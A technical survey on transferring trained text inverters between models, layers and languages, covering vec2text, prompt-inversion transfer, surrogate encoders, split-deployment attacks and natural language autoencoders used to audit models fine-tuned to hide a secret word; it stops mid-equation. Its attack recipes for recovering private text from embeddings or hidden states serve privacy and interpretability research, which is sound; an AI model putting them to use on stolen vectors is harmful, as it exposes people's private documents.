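# Transferring trained text inverters between language models, layers and languages

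## What an inverter is and why it is tied to one model

Language models and modern search engines convert text into vectors, which are lists of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, and compute with those vectors. An inverter is a model trained to reverse this conversion. It takes the vectors that another model, the target model, computed from a text and writes out that text or something close to it.

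People build inverters for two reasons. Companies keep vectors of emails, medical notes and internal documents in vector databases, which find the closest matches to a search and often hold no text. Anyone who steals those vectors may still be able to work out what the documents said. Researchers who study language models want to know what information a model holds at some point in its computation, and text recovered from the vectors at that point is one kind of evidence.

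An inverter normally works on one layer of one model. Transferring it means getting it to work on another model, layer or language without training a new one from scratch. The standard of comparison for any transfer is the native inverter, which is trained on vectors from the target model.

### From text to vectors

A tokenizer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with an ID number. The model looks up a starting vector for each ID and passes the sequence through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates the vectors in the light of one another. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) puts the whole path in one line:

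$$h_l(x) = \psi_l(E(T(x)))$$

Here $x$ is the text, $T$ the tokenizer, $E$ the lookup and $\psi_l$ the first $l$ layers. A hidden state, or activation, is the vector at one token position after a given layer.

A ten-token prompt therefore gives ten hidden states at every layer. In the small version of GPT-2, an early language model, each hidden state has 768 numbers, so the prompt gives 7,680 numbers per layer. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so the hidden state at position five depends only on the first five tokens. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) starts from a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under mild conditions, two different token sequences never produce the same last-layer hidden states in such a model. In principle, then, the hidden states determine the text, and the remaining problem is how to compute it.

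An embedding is a tighter squeeze: one vector of fixed length for a whole text, whether the text has ten tokens or three hundred. The model that produces it is an encoder. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, use a common recipe, which averages the last-layer hidden states of the $n$ tokens and rescales the result to length 1:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j, \qquad e = \frac{\bar{h}}{\lVert \bar{h} \rVert}$$

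Developers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. This goal doesn't require embeddings to keep the exact wording, so many people were surprised by how much of it they keep.

### Training a basic inverter

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) defines inversion as finding a function that turns an embedding $e$ back into a text approximately equal to the original. Trying every text is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{144}$ sequences of 32 tokens, so researchers usually learn the function from examples.

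Researchers first collect many ordinary texts, run each through the target model, and store the text and its vector as a known pair. They then feed the vector to a decoder, a language model that writes text one token at a time. A decoder takes token vectors from its own vocabulary as input, so a small network first converts the target model's vector into that form. *ctELM* (2026) describes an early method, GEIA, in which the converted vector takes the place of the first token. Later inverters spread it over several positions.

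In the third step the decoder predicts each token of the original text from the vector and the true tokens before it, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, e)$$

The term $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, e)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct token $x_t$. A correct token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. When the finished inverter runs on a stolen vector, it doesn't have the true tokens, so it continues from its own output, and an early mistake can cause more mistakes later in the text.

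The same approach works on hidden states. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), the decoder receives a single hidden state from position $i$ and must reproduce all the tokens up to that position. The method trains a separate adapter (the small converting module) for every layer it covers.

### Scoring a reconstruction

Papers give most of these scores either from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

- Exact match is the percentage of texts that come back complete and correct.
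- BLEU measures the overlap in short word sequences, usually up to four words long.
- Token F1 balances the share of output tokens that are correct against the share of original tokens recovered, and ignores order.
- ROUGE-L rests on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.
- BERTScore compares the two texts through another language model's vectors, so a near-synonym earns partial credit.
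- Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way: 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.
- Leakage rate is the percentage of reconstructions that reveal something about the original, according to a language model acting as judge.
- Top-1 accuracy, for vectors carried from one model's space into another's, is how often the nearest vector there belongs to the right text.
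- Fraction of variance explained (FVE) is the share of the variation in hidden states that a reconstruction captures, with 1 as perfect.

Cosine similarity needs the most careful interpretation, because a reconstruction's embedding can be close to the original's even when the two texts share almost no phrasing. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, ran a search-based attack on slightly noisy embeddings and got reconstructions with a cosine similarity of 0.96 but a BLEU of 0.01.

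### vec2text

Most current work builds on vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. It adds a second model, called a corrector, to the basic inverter. The basic inverter writes a first draft of the text, and the attacker sends that draft to the target encoder to get its embedding. The corrector then takes the target embedding, the draft's embedding, the difference between the two and the draft itself, and writes a new draft. The cycle can run for dozens of rounds.

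One test sentence was about a painter born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first draft had the date as 11 August 1974 and the town as Erlangen. The second draft had the right year, the third had the right day and town, and the fourth added the missing comma.

On 32-token texts embedded with GTR-base, an openly available encoder, the base model alone recovered none exactly. With 50 rounds of correction and a search that kept several drafts at each round, vec2text recovered 92%. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the figure was 60.9% at about the same length and 8% for texts averaging 81 tokens. Much of this accuracy depends on feedback from the encoder. With only one draft kept at a time, a corrector given the embeddings of its own drafts reached 52% exact matches after 50 rounds, compared with 4.2% for one without them. An attacker therefore needs access to the target encoder both to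 train the inverter and to use it.

Training took 5 million passages. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) note in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* that this means 5 million queries and about two days on four GPUs for every new encoder. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens at 35 dollars. Training on far fewer pairs of text and embedding does not work. When Chen and colleagues trained vec2text on 1,000 pairs, it scored below 18 out of 100 on ROUGE-L for all four encoders they tried.

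### What native inverters recover now

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text separately for two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and for GTR-base, using a corpus of 8.8 million web passages. They tested each inverter on 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long, or roughly a dozen words. These are the exact-match rates, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

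| Text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These rates are well below 92%, but they don't show that newer encoders leak less. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections, kept only one draft at a time and took their test texts from sources other than the training corpus. When they tested both encoders under these conditions, they recovered more from text-embedding-3-small than from the older GTR-base in every category.

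Some of the matches behind the 47.4% figure may be good guesses, because many of the health-related instructions follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of..." and the study has no baseline in which the decoder generates text without the embedding. Each figure also comes from a single training run, so the small gaps in the table are hard to interpret.

The target model also limits what any inverter can recover. With the same training recipe and clean vectors, Wang and colleagues reached a BLEU of 0.625 on GTR-base and 0.439 on GTE-base, another open encoder. They suggest that GTE's training may preserve less token-level detail, or that their decoder, which is related to GTR, suits GTR better. Either way, a transferred inverter that does poorly on GTE should be compared with a native GTE inverter, which also does worse than a native GTR one.

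### Why an inverter fails on another model

A small change to its input can make an inverter far less accurate. Wang and colleagues added random noise to GTR-base embeddings, leaving each noisy vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.92 to its clean version. The BLEU score of an inverter trained on clean vectors fell from 0.625 to 0.135.

Vectors from a different model are usually much further off than that. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, embedded the same texts with pairs of encoders and compared the raw vectors. For most pairs the cosine similarity was between −0.03 and 0.04, as expected for unrelated directions. When they ranked 8,192 candidate vectors by closeness, the correct match ranked about 4,100th on average, no better than chance.

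The most obvious obstacle is that encoders produce vectors of different lengths. GTR-base produces 768 numbers per text, mistral-embed 1,024 and text-embedding-3-small 1,536. The first layer of an inverter is a matrix built for one input length, so it cannot accept a vector of any other length. Elaasar and Lopes had to change the vec2text code because it assumed 1,536 numbers for every commercial encoder.

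Having the same number of dimensions does not help much, because the axes differ. Encoder training rewards the correct angles between vectors, and rotating the whole space leaves every angle unchanged. The direction that represents a given meaning therefore depends on accidents such as the random starting values. Suppose one model places "dog" at (1, 0) and "invoice" at (0, 1), while another places them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Both models keep the two words 90 degrees apart, so both are equally good for search. An inverter trained on the first model would turn the second model's "dog" into "invoice".

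A third difference is scale. Some encoders return vectors of length 1 and others do not, and hidden states have no standard length. This is easy to fix for embeddings by dividing each vector by its length, as Elaasar and Lopes did with Mistral's.

Some inverters depend more on the tokenizer than others. Two models may split the same sentence at different places, so the fifth hidden state in one need not correspond to the fifth in the other. A single embedding has no token positions to align, and Chen and colleagues found that encoders sharing a tokenizer with their decoder were no easier to invert than the rest. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an inverter for recovering hidden prompts, which depends most strictly on the tokenizer. Its input is the probability that a language model gives to each possible next token, a list of 32,000 numbers, one for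 each entry in the vocabulary.

Some related models are exceptions. In the comparison by Jha and colleagues, the encoders GTE, E5 and Stella, all built on the older language model BERT, had cosine similarities of 0.38 to 0.68 with one another, and the nearest vector almost always belonged to the right text. Even unrelated models tend to place the same texts close together, and most transfer methods depend on this.

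### What access someone has

How much of this mismatch a person can repair depends on what they can get from the target model. Six kinds of access matter.

- The bare vectors are the minimum: some embeddings or hidden states from an unknown source.
- The identity of the model tells an attacker which inverter to use or train. The length of the vectors already narrows the choice.
- Unpaired vectors in bulk show the overall shape of the target's space, without any of the texts. Jha and colleagues typically used a million embeddings from each of two encoders, computed from different texts.
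- Known pairs tie particular points in the space to particular texts. They may come from a leak, or from a document that the attacker knows is in the database.
- Queries to the target model produce known pairs on demand and let an attacker check a draft. Any paying customer of a commercial encoder has them.
- The weights, meaning the model's full set of parameters, allow anyone to run the model, see its hidden states and calculate how a change in the input would change them.

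A model's identity is hard to keep secret. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, identified the encoder behind a search system without seeing any vectors. They sent it queries and compared the documents it returned with those that each of 13 candidate encoders would have returned. Strings of random letters worked well, because encoders differ in which documents they match to nonsense. The attack works only if the document collection is public and the right encoder is among the candidates. Raelijohn and colleagues also compared six inversion attacks and found that all of them needed either queries or known pairs. The method of Jha and colleagues needs neither, but it does need vectors in bulk.

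Access to a model's weights can make a trained inverter unnecessary. Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last-layer hidden states by adjusting a trial input until the model reproduced those states. An earlier program, SIPIT, recovered every prompt in their comparison and took less than a second per token.

An attacker may have only the vectors and has to find or guess everything else. An auditor, who examines a model with its owner's permission or works on one with published weights, usually has the weights and whatever can be computed from them. Auditors often know the input text too. To learn what a particular hidden state contains, many use a verbalizer, a language model trained to describe the contents in words. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* treats inversion as the warm-up for this task and suggests that such descriptions may help uncover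 information a model conceals.

The main obstacle for an auditor is the time and computing power needed to train each new inverter. Elaasar and Lopes needed more than 61 hours on five GPUs for text-embedding-3-small alone, and a large language model has dozens of layers and a new version every few months.

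## Using an inverter unchanged on a related model

The least demanding way to transfer an inverter is to run it on another model's vectors without further training. This requires only the vectors, with no known text-vector pairs or queries to the other model. It works only if the new vectors have the same format as those in the inverter's training data and the same text produces roughly the same numbers in both models.

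A fine-tuned copy of the original model often meets both conditions. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a task or style. It starts from the existing weights, so the copy keeps the same layers and vector length and, for the most part, the same directions for the same meanings. A common light version, LoRA, freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

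If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $B$ and $A$ have an inner width of 16, the correction is built from about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. It therefore usually changes the hidden states only slightly, although a small correction can have a large effect on some inputs.

Two sizes of one model family are less alike. Developers usually train each size separately, and the hidden states have different lengths, so an inverter that reads them can't be reused. The models do share a tokenizer and therefore a vocabulary. Each outputs a list of probabilities, one for every possible next token, and a given position in the list stands for the same token in every size.

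Embeddings rarely meet the second condition. In tests by Wang and colleagues, slight noise ruined an inverter's output, and the embeddings of even related encoders such as GTE and E5 differ by far more than that.

### From a small model to a larger one

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and colleagues tested transfer between sizes with their inverter for hidden prompts. It takes the logarithms of the 32,000 next-token probabilities $v$ and cuts the list into 42 pieces of $d = 768$ numbers, padding the last piece with zeros. Each piece goes through its own small network:

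$$c_i = \mathrm{MLP}_i\left(\log v_{d(i-1):di}\right)$$

The 42 resulting vectors go into T5-base, a language model with 222 million parameters, which generates the prompt. Each small network always receives the same 768 vocabulary entries, so the inverter only works on a target model with the same vocabulary in the same order.

Morris and colleagues trained one inverter on Llama-2 7B and another on Llama-2 7B Chat, the version that Meta tuned for conversation. They then ran both on the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions without changing them. The scores are token F1, from 0 to 100:

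| Inverter trained on | Tested on | General instructions | Code prompts | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | 77.7 | 76.3 | 56.2 |
| 7B | 13B | 54.9 | 48.4 | 44.3 |
| 7B | 70B | 53.0 | 52.1 | 44.8 |
| 7B Chat | 7B Chat | 75.8 | 76.6 | 55.6 |
| 7B Chat | 13B Chat | 43.6 | 37.3 | 32.5 |
| 7B Chat | 70B Chat | 43.1 | 36.5 | 32.2 |

Morris and colleagues describe this as reasonable transfer. On general instructions, the plain inverter lost about 23 to 25 points of token F1 and the chat inverter about 32. Their scores were still higher than the 25.4 GPT-4 got on the same kind of prompt when it guessed from a few examples and 7B Chat's most likely next tokens. But token F1 ignores word order, and the transfer results don't include exact matches, so it is unclear how many prompts the inverters recovered exactly.

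Mismatch between the models is a more likely cause of the loss than larger models revealing less information. The 70B models were about as easy to invert as the 13B ones, and when Morris and colleagues trained a native inverter for each size of GPT-2, the BLEU scores were within one point of one another. The inverter needed almost the whole probability list to work well, including thousands of very unlikely tokens, and two models in a family can agree closely on the likely next words but still differ on the unlikely ones. Meta also tuned each chat model separately, which may have pushed their probabilities further apart and would explain the larger loss.

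### More accurate inverters do not always transfer better

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, built a much stronger inverter for the same task. It relies on how a language model computes its probabilities. The model multiplies its final hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ with one row $w_i$ per token, then rescales the results so that they form probabilities. The rescaling cancels out when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

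$$\log p_i - \log p_V = (w_i - w_V) \cdot h$$

Here $V$ is the last token in the vocabulary. If $h$ has $D$ numbers, then $D$ suitable differences are enough to recover it up to a fixed linear transformation. Keeping only these differences compresses each list of 32,000 probabilities into a few thousand numbers without losing information, so the inverter can use the probabilities from many steps of the model's answer instead of only the first. The best version exactly recovered 51.1% of general instructions to Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 23.4% for the inverter of Morris and colleagues.

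The compressed vectors belong to one model's hidden space, so Nazir and colleagues added a conversion step for new targets. They take the log-probabilities $\ell$ of the tokens that both vocabularies contain and find the vector $x$ that best solves

$$W_{\text{shared}}\, x = \ell_{\text{shared}}$$

where $W$ comes from the model the inverter was trained on. The solution is roughly the hidden state with which that model would have produced the target's probabilities. This requires no known pairs and leaves the inverter as it is. It does require more shared tokens than there are numbers in the hidden state. Llama 2 shares 24,184 of its 32,000 tokens with Mistral's model and 9,651 with Llama 3.

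Nazir and colleagues transferred a version trained on 16 steps of output. On general instructions, its token F1 fell from 84.2 on Llama 2 7B Chat to 47.4 on Llama 2 13B, just above the older inverter's 43.6. On Anthropic's prompts it scored 23.8, below the older inverter's 32.5. On code it still beat the older inverter, 48.0 to 37.3. They suggest that the inverter learns features specific to the model it was trained on, which improve its results on that model but worsen them on others.

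Their test on Mistral 7B Instruct fits that explanation. They compared their inverter, which uses probabilities, with output2prompt, an earlier inverter that uses only the text of a model's answers. On Llama 2 7B Chat, their inverter scored higher, 84.2 against 79.5. On Mistral, output2prompt scored higher, 61.0 against 37.7.

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, tested text-based inverters on more targets. Their own method trains an encoder that converts an answer into input vectors for a language model, which then writes out the likely prompt. They trained the encoder on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat and reused it for four other models without fine-tuning. These are the average token F1 scores over eight sets of user prompts:

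| Target model | Ye and colleagues | output2prompt | GPT-4o with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat (native) | 65.9 | 60.2 | 51.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 64.5 | 59.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.4 | 50.1 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.3 | 53.4 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.4 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

The inverter's score barely dropped on Llama 2 13B. It dropped ten points on Llama 3 8B, but GPT-4o, which had no training on any of these targets, also scored about seven points lower there than on Llama 2 7B Chat. Llama 3's answers may therefore contain less information about the prompt, which would explain much of the inverter's drop. Inverters trained on the new targets would settle this, but the comparison includes none.

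Exact recovery transferred less well. Ye and colleagues' method recovered 10.4% of prompts exactly on the model it was trained on, 6.8% on Llama 2 13B and 0.9% on Qwen2 7B. An inverter that reads text is easy to use on another model because there are no axes or vector lengths to match, but after transfer it mostly recovers what a prompt was about rather than its exact wording.

### Verbalizers on fine-tuned copies

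An auditor often wants to examine a fine-tuned copy of a model that already has a trained verbalizer. Whether that verbalizer still works on the copy matters most for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which are expensive to train. An NLA pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor that tries to rebuild the hidden state from the verbalizer's description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in 2026 and released NLAs for four models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each works on a single layer, about two thirds of the way through its model.

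Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran these four NLAs on fine-tuned versions of the same models. They first rescale all hidden states to the same length, so the error between two of them depends only on the angle:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(a,b) = 2\,(1 - \cos(a,b))$$

They then score each NLA by its fraction of variance explained (FVE), where $z$ is a hidden state and $\hat z$ its reconstruction:

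$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MSE}(z,\hat z)]}{\sigma^2}$$

The denominator $\sigma^2$ measures how widely the original model's hidden states vary across neutral prompts. The same unit serves for activation shift, which measures how far fine-tuning has moved the hidden state at one position in one prompt:

$$\mathrm{ActShift} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(h_{\text{fine-tuned}},\, h_{\text{original}})}{\sigma^2}$$

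A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means fine-tuning moved the hidden state about as far as hidden states typically vary between neutral prompts. If $\sigma^2$ were 0.5, for example, a cosine similarity of 0.9 between the old and new hidden states would give a shift of 0.4.

Most of the test models were Taboo models, which researchers fine-tune with LoRA to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used 20 for each original model, all with different words. They compared ten neutral sentences with ten in-domain prompts meant to elicit the secret word, and took hidden states from four positions in each.

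| Original model | Mean FVE change, in-domain | Median shift, in-domain | Mean FVE change, neutral | Median shift, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.101 | 0.300 | +0.091 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.019 | 0.263 | +0.045 | 0.097 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.045 | 0.516 | +0.048 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.309 | 0.720 | −0.075 | 0.177 |

Reuse reduced accuracy little or not at all for three of the four models. The small in-domain losses on the Gemma models were not statistically significant for any single Taboo model. On Llama, the NLA did significantly worse on every Taboo model, with in-domain losses between 0.24 and 0.39. But Llama's NLA started from a higher FVE than the others, and after these losses it was still about as accurate as Qwen's NLA on the original Qwen.

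The gains on Qwen may not reflect better descriptions. FVE always uses the original model's $\sigma^2$, so a fine-tuned model could score higher simply because its hidden states are more alike and therefore easier to reconstruct.

The original NLA can be reused on some other versions of Qwen2.5-7B, but not all. FVE didn't change significantly for three models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, or for one lightly tuned to sound more human. It fell so far on Qwen2.5-Coder that Blasi Núñez and colleagues consider the original NLA unusable there. Qwen2.5-Coder's developers trained the Qwen2.5 base model on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code, and then taught it to follow instructions, so it shares only that base model with the instruction-following model the NLA was built for.

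### Why activation shift does not explain all of the loss

A larger shift did not consistently mean a larger loss. Llama had the largest of both, but Gemma-3-27B lost only 0.045 with an in-domain shift of 0.516, more than two thirds of Llama's. Qwen2.5-7B shifted slightly more than Gemma-3-12B and gained.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also fitted a line to each model's individual hidden states. FVE fell by 0.28 per unit of shift for Llama and by 0.08 and 0.10 for the two Gemma models, while Qwen showed practically no relationship. At the steeper Gemma rate, Llama's median in-domain shift of 0.72 would have lowered FVE by about 0.07. The actual average loss was more than four times that, so Llama's NLA also loses more FVE for a given amount of shift.

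The reason is unknown. Each model has only one NLA, so the comparison can't separate the effects of model size, layer choice and training run. The direction of a shift may matter as well as its size, since a hidden state could move far and still resemble something in the NLA's training data.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend measuring the shift before reusing an NLA, which only requires running the same prompts through both models and comparing the hidden states. A small shift suggests the NLA can be reused, since the change in FVE was around zero for all four models when the shift was small. Large shifts are harder to interpret because the same value was harmless for one NLA and damaging for another.

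### Whether the descriptions remain useful

FVE tests the verbalizer and the reconstructor together. A correct description could still score badly because the reconstructor learned to produce the original model's hidden states, not the fine-tuned copy's. A more direct test is whether the description contains the information an auditor wants.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran this test on twelve Taboo models in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, a paper that shares most of its authors with the FVE study. They made these models by fine-tuning each of the four original models to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow", then applied the released verbalizers unchanged to every token position. The descriptions included the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

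A common objection to such methods is that a verbalizer might manage this just by repeating nearby text. Torrielli and colleagues therefore looked separately at four prompts that ask for the secret without containing any of the three words. For a given original model, the prompt text was the same whichever word the fine-tuned copy was hiding, so the verbalizers must have picked up any difference from the hidden states. The correct word appeared at 12% to 25% of positions, and either of the wrong words at no more than 2.8%. Another language model, judging the descriptions one at a time, found the secret in about 16% of those for Llama and 30% for Gemma-3-27B. Llama's NLA still worked, but it was the weakest on this test too.

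Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tried isolating what fine-tuning changed. They subtracted the original model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's and gave the verbalizer the difference, a kind of input it was not trained on. This revealed the secret word for most Taboo models. The best positions were often in the fixed text before the user's prompt, so an auditor could find the word without designing a special prompt or having the fine-tuned model generate anything.

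This method produces false positives. For Qwen, the word "book" came up in 40% of the descriptions of models that were hiding some other word. An auditor therefore needs to compare the results with those for other fine-tuned models before trusting a word that keeps appearing.

The method was less successful with broader changes in behaviour. For the three Qwen models trained on harmful advice, an automated grader scored from 1 to 5 how well each auditing method identified the purpose of the fine-tuning. NLAs averaged 2.67, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only chat with the models and 3.55 for the Activation Difference Lens, an existing method for comparing hidden states. The NLA descriptions usually opened with the format of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned its subject only in passing.

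Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained Qwen's NLA further on differences from six Taboo models, mixed with word analogies, and then ran it on seven Taboo models it had not seen. The share of descriptions with the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. For Gemma-3-12B, the same approach raised the share only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

### Across model families

Models from different families do not share weights and usually do not share a vocabulary. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used Mistral's Ministral 8B to verbalize hidden states from Llama 3 8B. They tried two methods, Patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning (LIT). Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into a language model's computation and has the model complete a sentence about it. LIT trains a language model to answer questions about hidden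 states.

Li and colleagues fitted a map from Llama's hidden states to Ministral's for Patchscopes, and trained Ministral on Llama's hidden states for LIT, so neither test involved completely unchanged reuse. Even so, Patchscopes gave inconsistent results, and LIT mostly failed on kinds of questions absent from its training data. When the hidden states came from a phrase about paella, Ministral gave the dish's country of origin as Japan. With Patchscopes, a hidden state from a sentence about the iPhone led to a description of the National Cash Register Company.

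Li and colleagues picked these examples because they were failures, but they report that most other answers were not close either. They acknowledge that better training might have helped. The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. When Llama verbalized its own hidden states, average accuracy was 0.38 or 0.49 depending on how the runs were distributed across GPUs.

Without any map or training, the results would probably be worse, because the same direction can represent unrelated things in two model families. A verbalizer can stay unchanged if trained adapters first translate the other model's hidden states. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses this method with the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA to get informative descriptions of several other models.

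## Training on a surrogate that imitates the target

When no existing inverter fits the target model, an attacker or auditor can build a surrogate, a model they control that produces roughly the same vectors as the target for the same text. They can run any public text through the surrogate to create training pairs for an inverter. An attacker can also test a guess by running the candidate text through the surrogate and comparing the result with the stolen vector. Both uses depend on how closely the surrogate imitates the target.

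### When the weights are public

If the target's weights are public, an attacker can download an exact copy and run unlimited texts through it. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, used a copy of a public Llama model to produce 2.68 million pairs of prompts and hidden states, and trained an inverter on them. They then applied the inverter to hidden states they had estimated rather than read directly, and recovered the meaning of prompts but not their exact wording. Similarly, once an attacker has identified an open encoder, for example with the retrieval test of Raelijohn and colleagues, they can use a downloaded copy to train a native inverter.

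Many organisations fine-tune a public model on private data and don't release the result, so the public original is an imperfect surrogate for it. Researchers have measured how well this surrogate works in split deployments, where a user's device runs the first layers of a model and sends the hidden states to a server that runs the rest. The text stays on the device, but the server may have the public version of the layers that produced the hidden states.

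Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-2 and attacked their hidden states, using either the public model's first layers or the fine-tuned ones. The attack fits a simple decoder on public text to propose 32 candidate tokens for each position. It then runs the candidates through the chosen layers and keeps the two partial texts whose hidden states best match those under attack.

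| Hidden states taken after | Layers the attacker has | Tokens recovered | 32-token passages recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | Public | 97.4% | 43.1% |
| Layer 3 | Fine-tuned | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Layer 6 | Public | 94.2% | 13.7% |
| Layer 6 | Fine-tuned | 94.8% | 20.2% |

Using the public layers lowered token accuracy by less than one percentage point. At layer 6, it reduced the number of exact matches by about a third, because a single wrong token stops a passage from counting as an exact match. This was a mild test, since Politis and Pappas fine-tuned a small model on only 128 short passages.

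Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, attacked fine-tuned versions of three larger models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The user keeps the first and last layers, and the server has the fine-tuned middle layers and the whole original model. The server guesses the model's answer by passing the middle layers' output through the original last layers. It guesses the prompt with a small inverter trained on 50 samples, then adjusts both guesses until the original first layers reproduce the hidden states it observed. The BLEU score, averaged over prompt and answer, ranged from 0.80 to 0.99. Gu and colleagues attribute these scores to fine-tuned weights staying close to the originals.

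An earlier defence, DualGuard, pushes the user's layers away from their public versions before the main fine-tuning. It reduced the score to between 0.30 and 0.61. Gu and colleagues' own defence both moves the weights away and limits how much information about the text the hidden states carry. It reduced the score to 0.27 or less in every test. Limiting this information alone kept the score at or below 0.29, so moving the weights probably accounts for only part of the protection.

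### Copying a closed encoder through queries

The weights of commercial encoders are secret, but customers can query the models. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, trained BERT models to reproduce the embeddings of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. A linear layer converts BERT's output to the length of the original embedding, and training maximises the cosine similarity between the two. The 8.7 million embeddings cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere.

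In one test, each copy embedded the search queries and the original model embedded the documents, so the search worked only if both used the same space. The larger Cohere copy averaged 51.9 out of 100 for ranking relevant documents first, compared with 52.8 for Cohere's own model. The OpenAI copy scored 47.4, compared with 52.5 for OpenAI's own model. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model is itself a version of BERT, which may have made it easier to copy.

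The copies were evaluated on search, not inversion. An attacker who can make 8.7 million queries could also train a native inverter, since vec2text needed only 5 million. A copy would be more useful after access to the encoder has ended, because the attacker could still check drafts against the copy.

### Imitating an unknown encoder from leaked pairs

Most work on inversion, including Elaasar and Lopes's, assumes that the attacker knows the encoder and can query it freely. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, drop both assumptions. Their attacker holds stolen embeddings and a small leaked set of texts paired with their embeddings, but doesn't know which encoder produced them. Of the six inversion attacks that Raelijohn and colleagues compared, this is the only one they list as needing no access to the encoder.

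The surrogate $\hat\phi$ consists of a public encoder, GTR-base, whose weights stay fixed, and an adapter that converts GTR's embeddings to the target's length and, as far as possible, to the target's values. Huang and colleagues call the adapter a small neural network in one place and a simple linear transformation in another. It maps from the attacker's space to the target's, while other attacks fit linear maps in the opposite direction.

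Two consistency losses train the adapter on the leaked texts. For a batch of $N$ texts, let $E_P$ contain the target's embeddings and $E_S$ the surrogate's, one row per text. The first loss is the mean squared error between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}} = \mathrm{MSE}(E_P, E_S)$$

This compares the two embeddings of each text separately. The second loss compares the relationships between texts. $Q_P$ and $Q_S$ are tables of the cosine similarity between every two texts in the batch, according to the target and the surrogate:

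$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\lVert Q_P - Q_S \rVert_F^2$$

The right-hand side is the average squared difference between the two tables. If the target gives two sentences a similarity of 0.8 and the surrogate gives them 0.5, the squared difference for that pair is 0.09.

The attacker also needs far more text than the leaked set contains, so the surrogate embeds a large external corpus. Its embeddings of these new texts may differ in some consistent way from real target embeddings, and a decoder trained on them could then fail on the real ones. To reduce the difference, Huang and colleagues add a discriminator $C$, a small network that estimates the probability that an embedding came from the target. The discriminator and the surrogate train in turn, with opposite goals:

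$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \min_{\hat\phi}\max_{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{e_p}[\log C(e_p)] + \mathbb{E}_{e_t}[\log(1 - C(e_t))]$$

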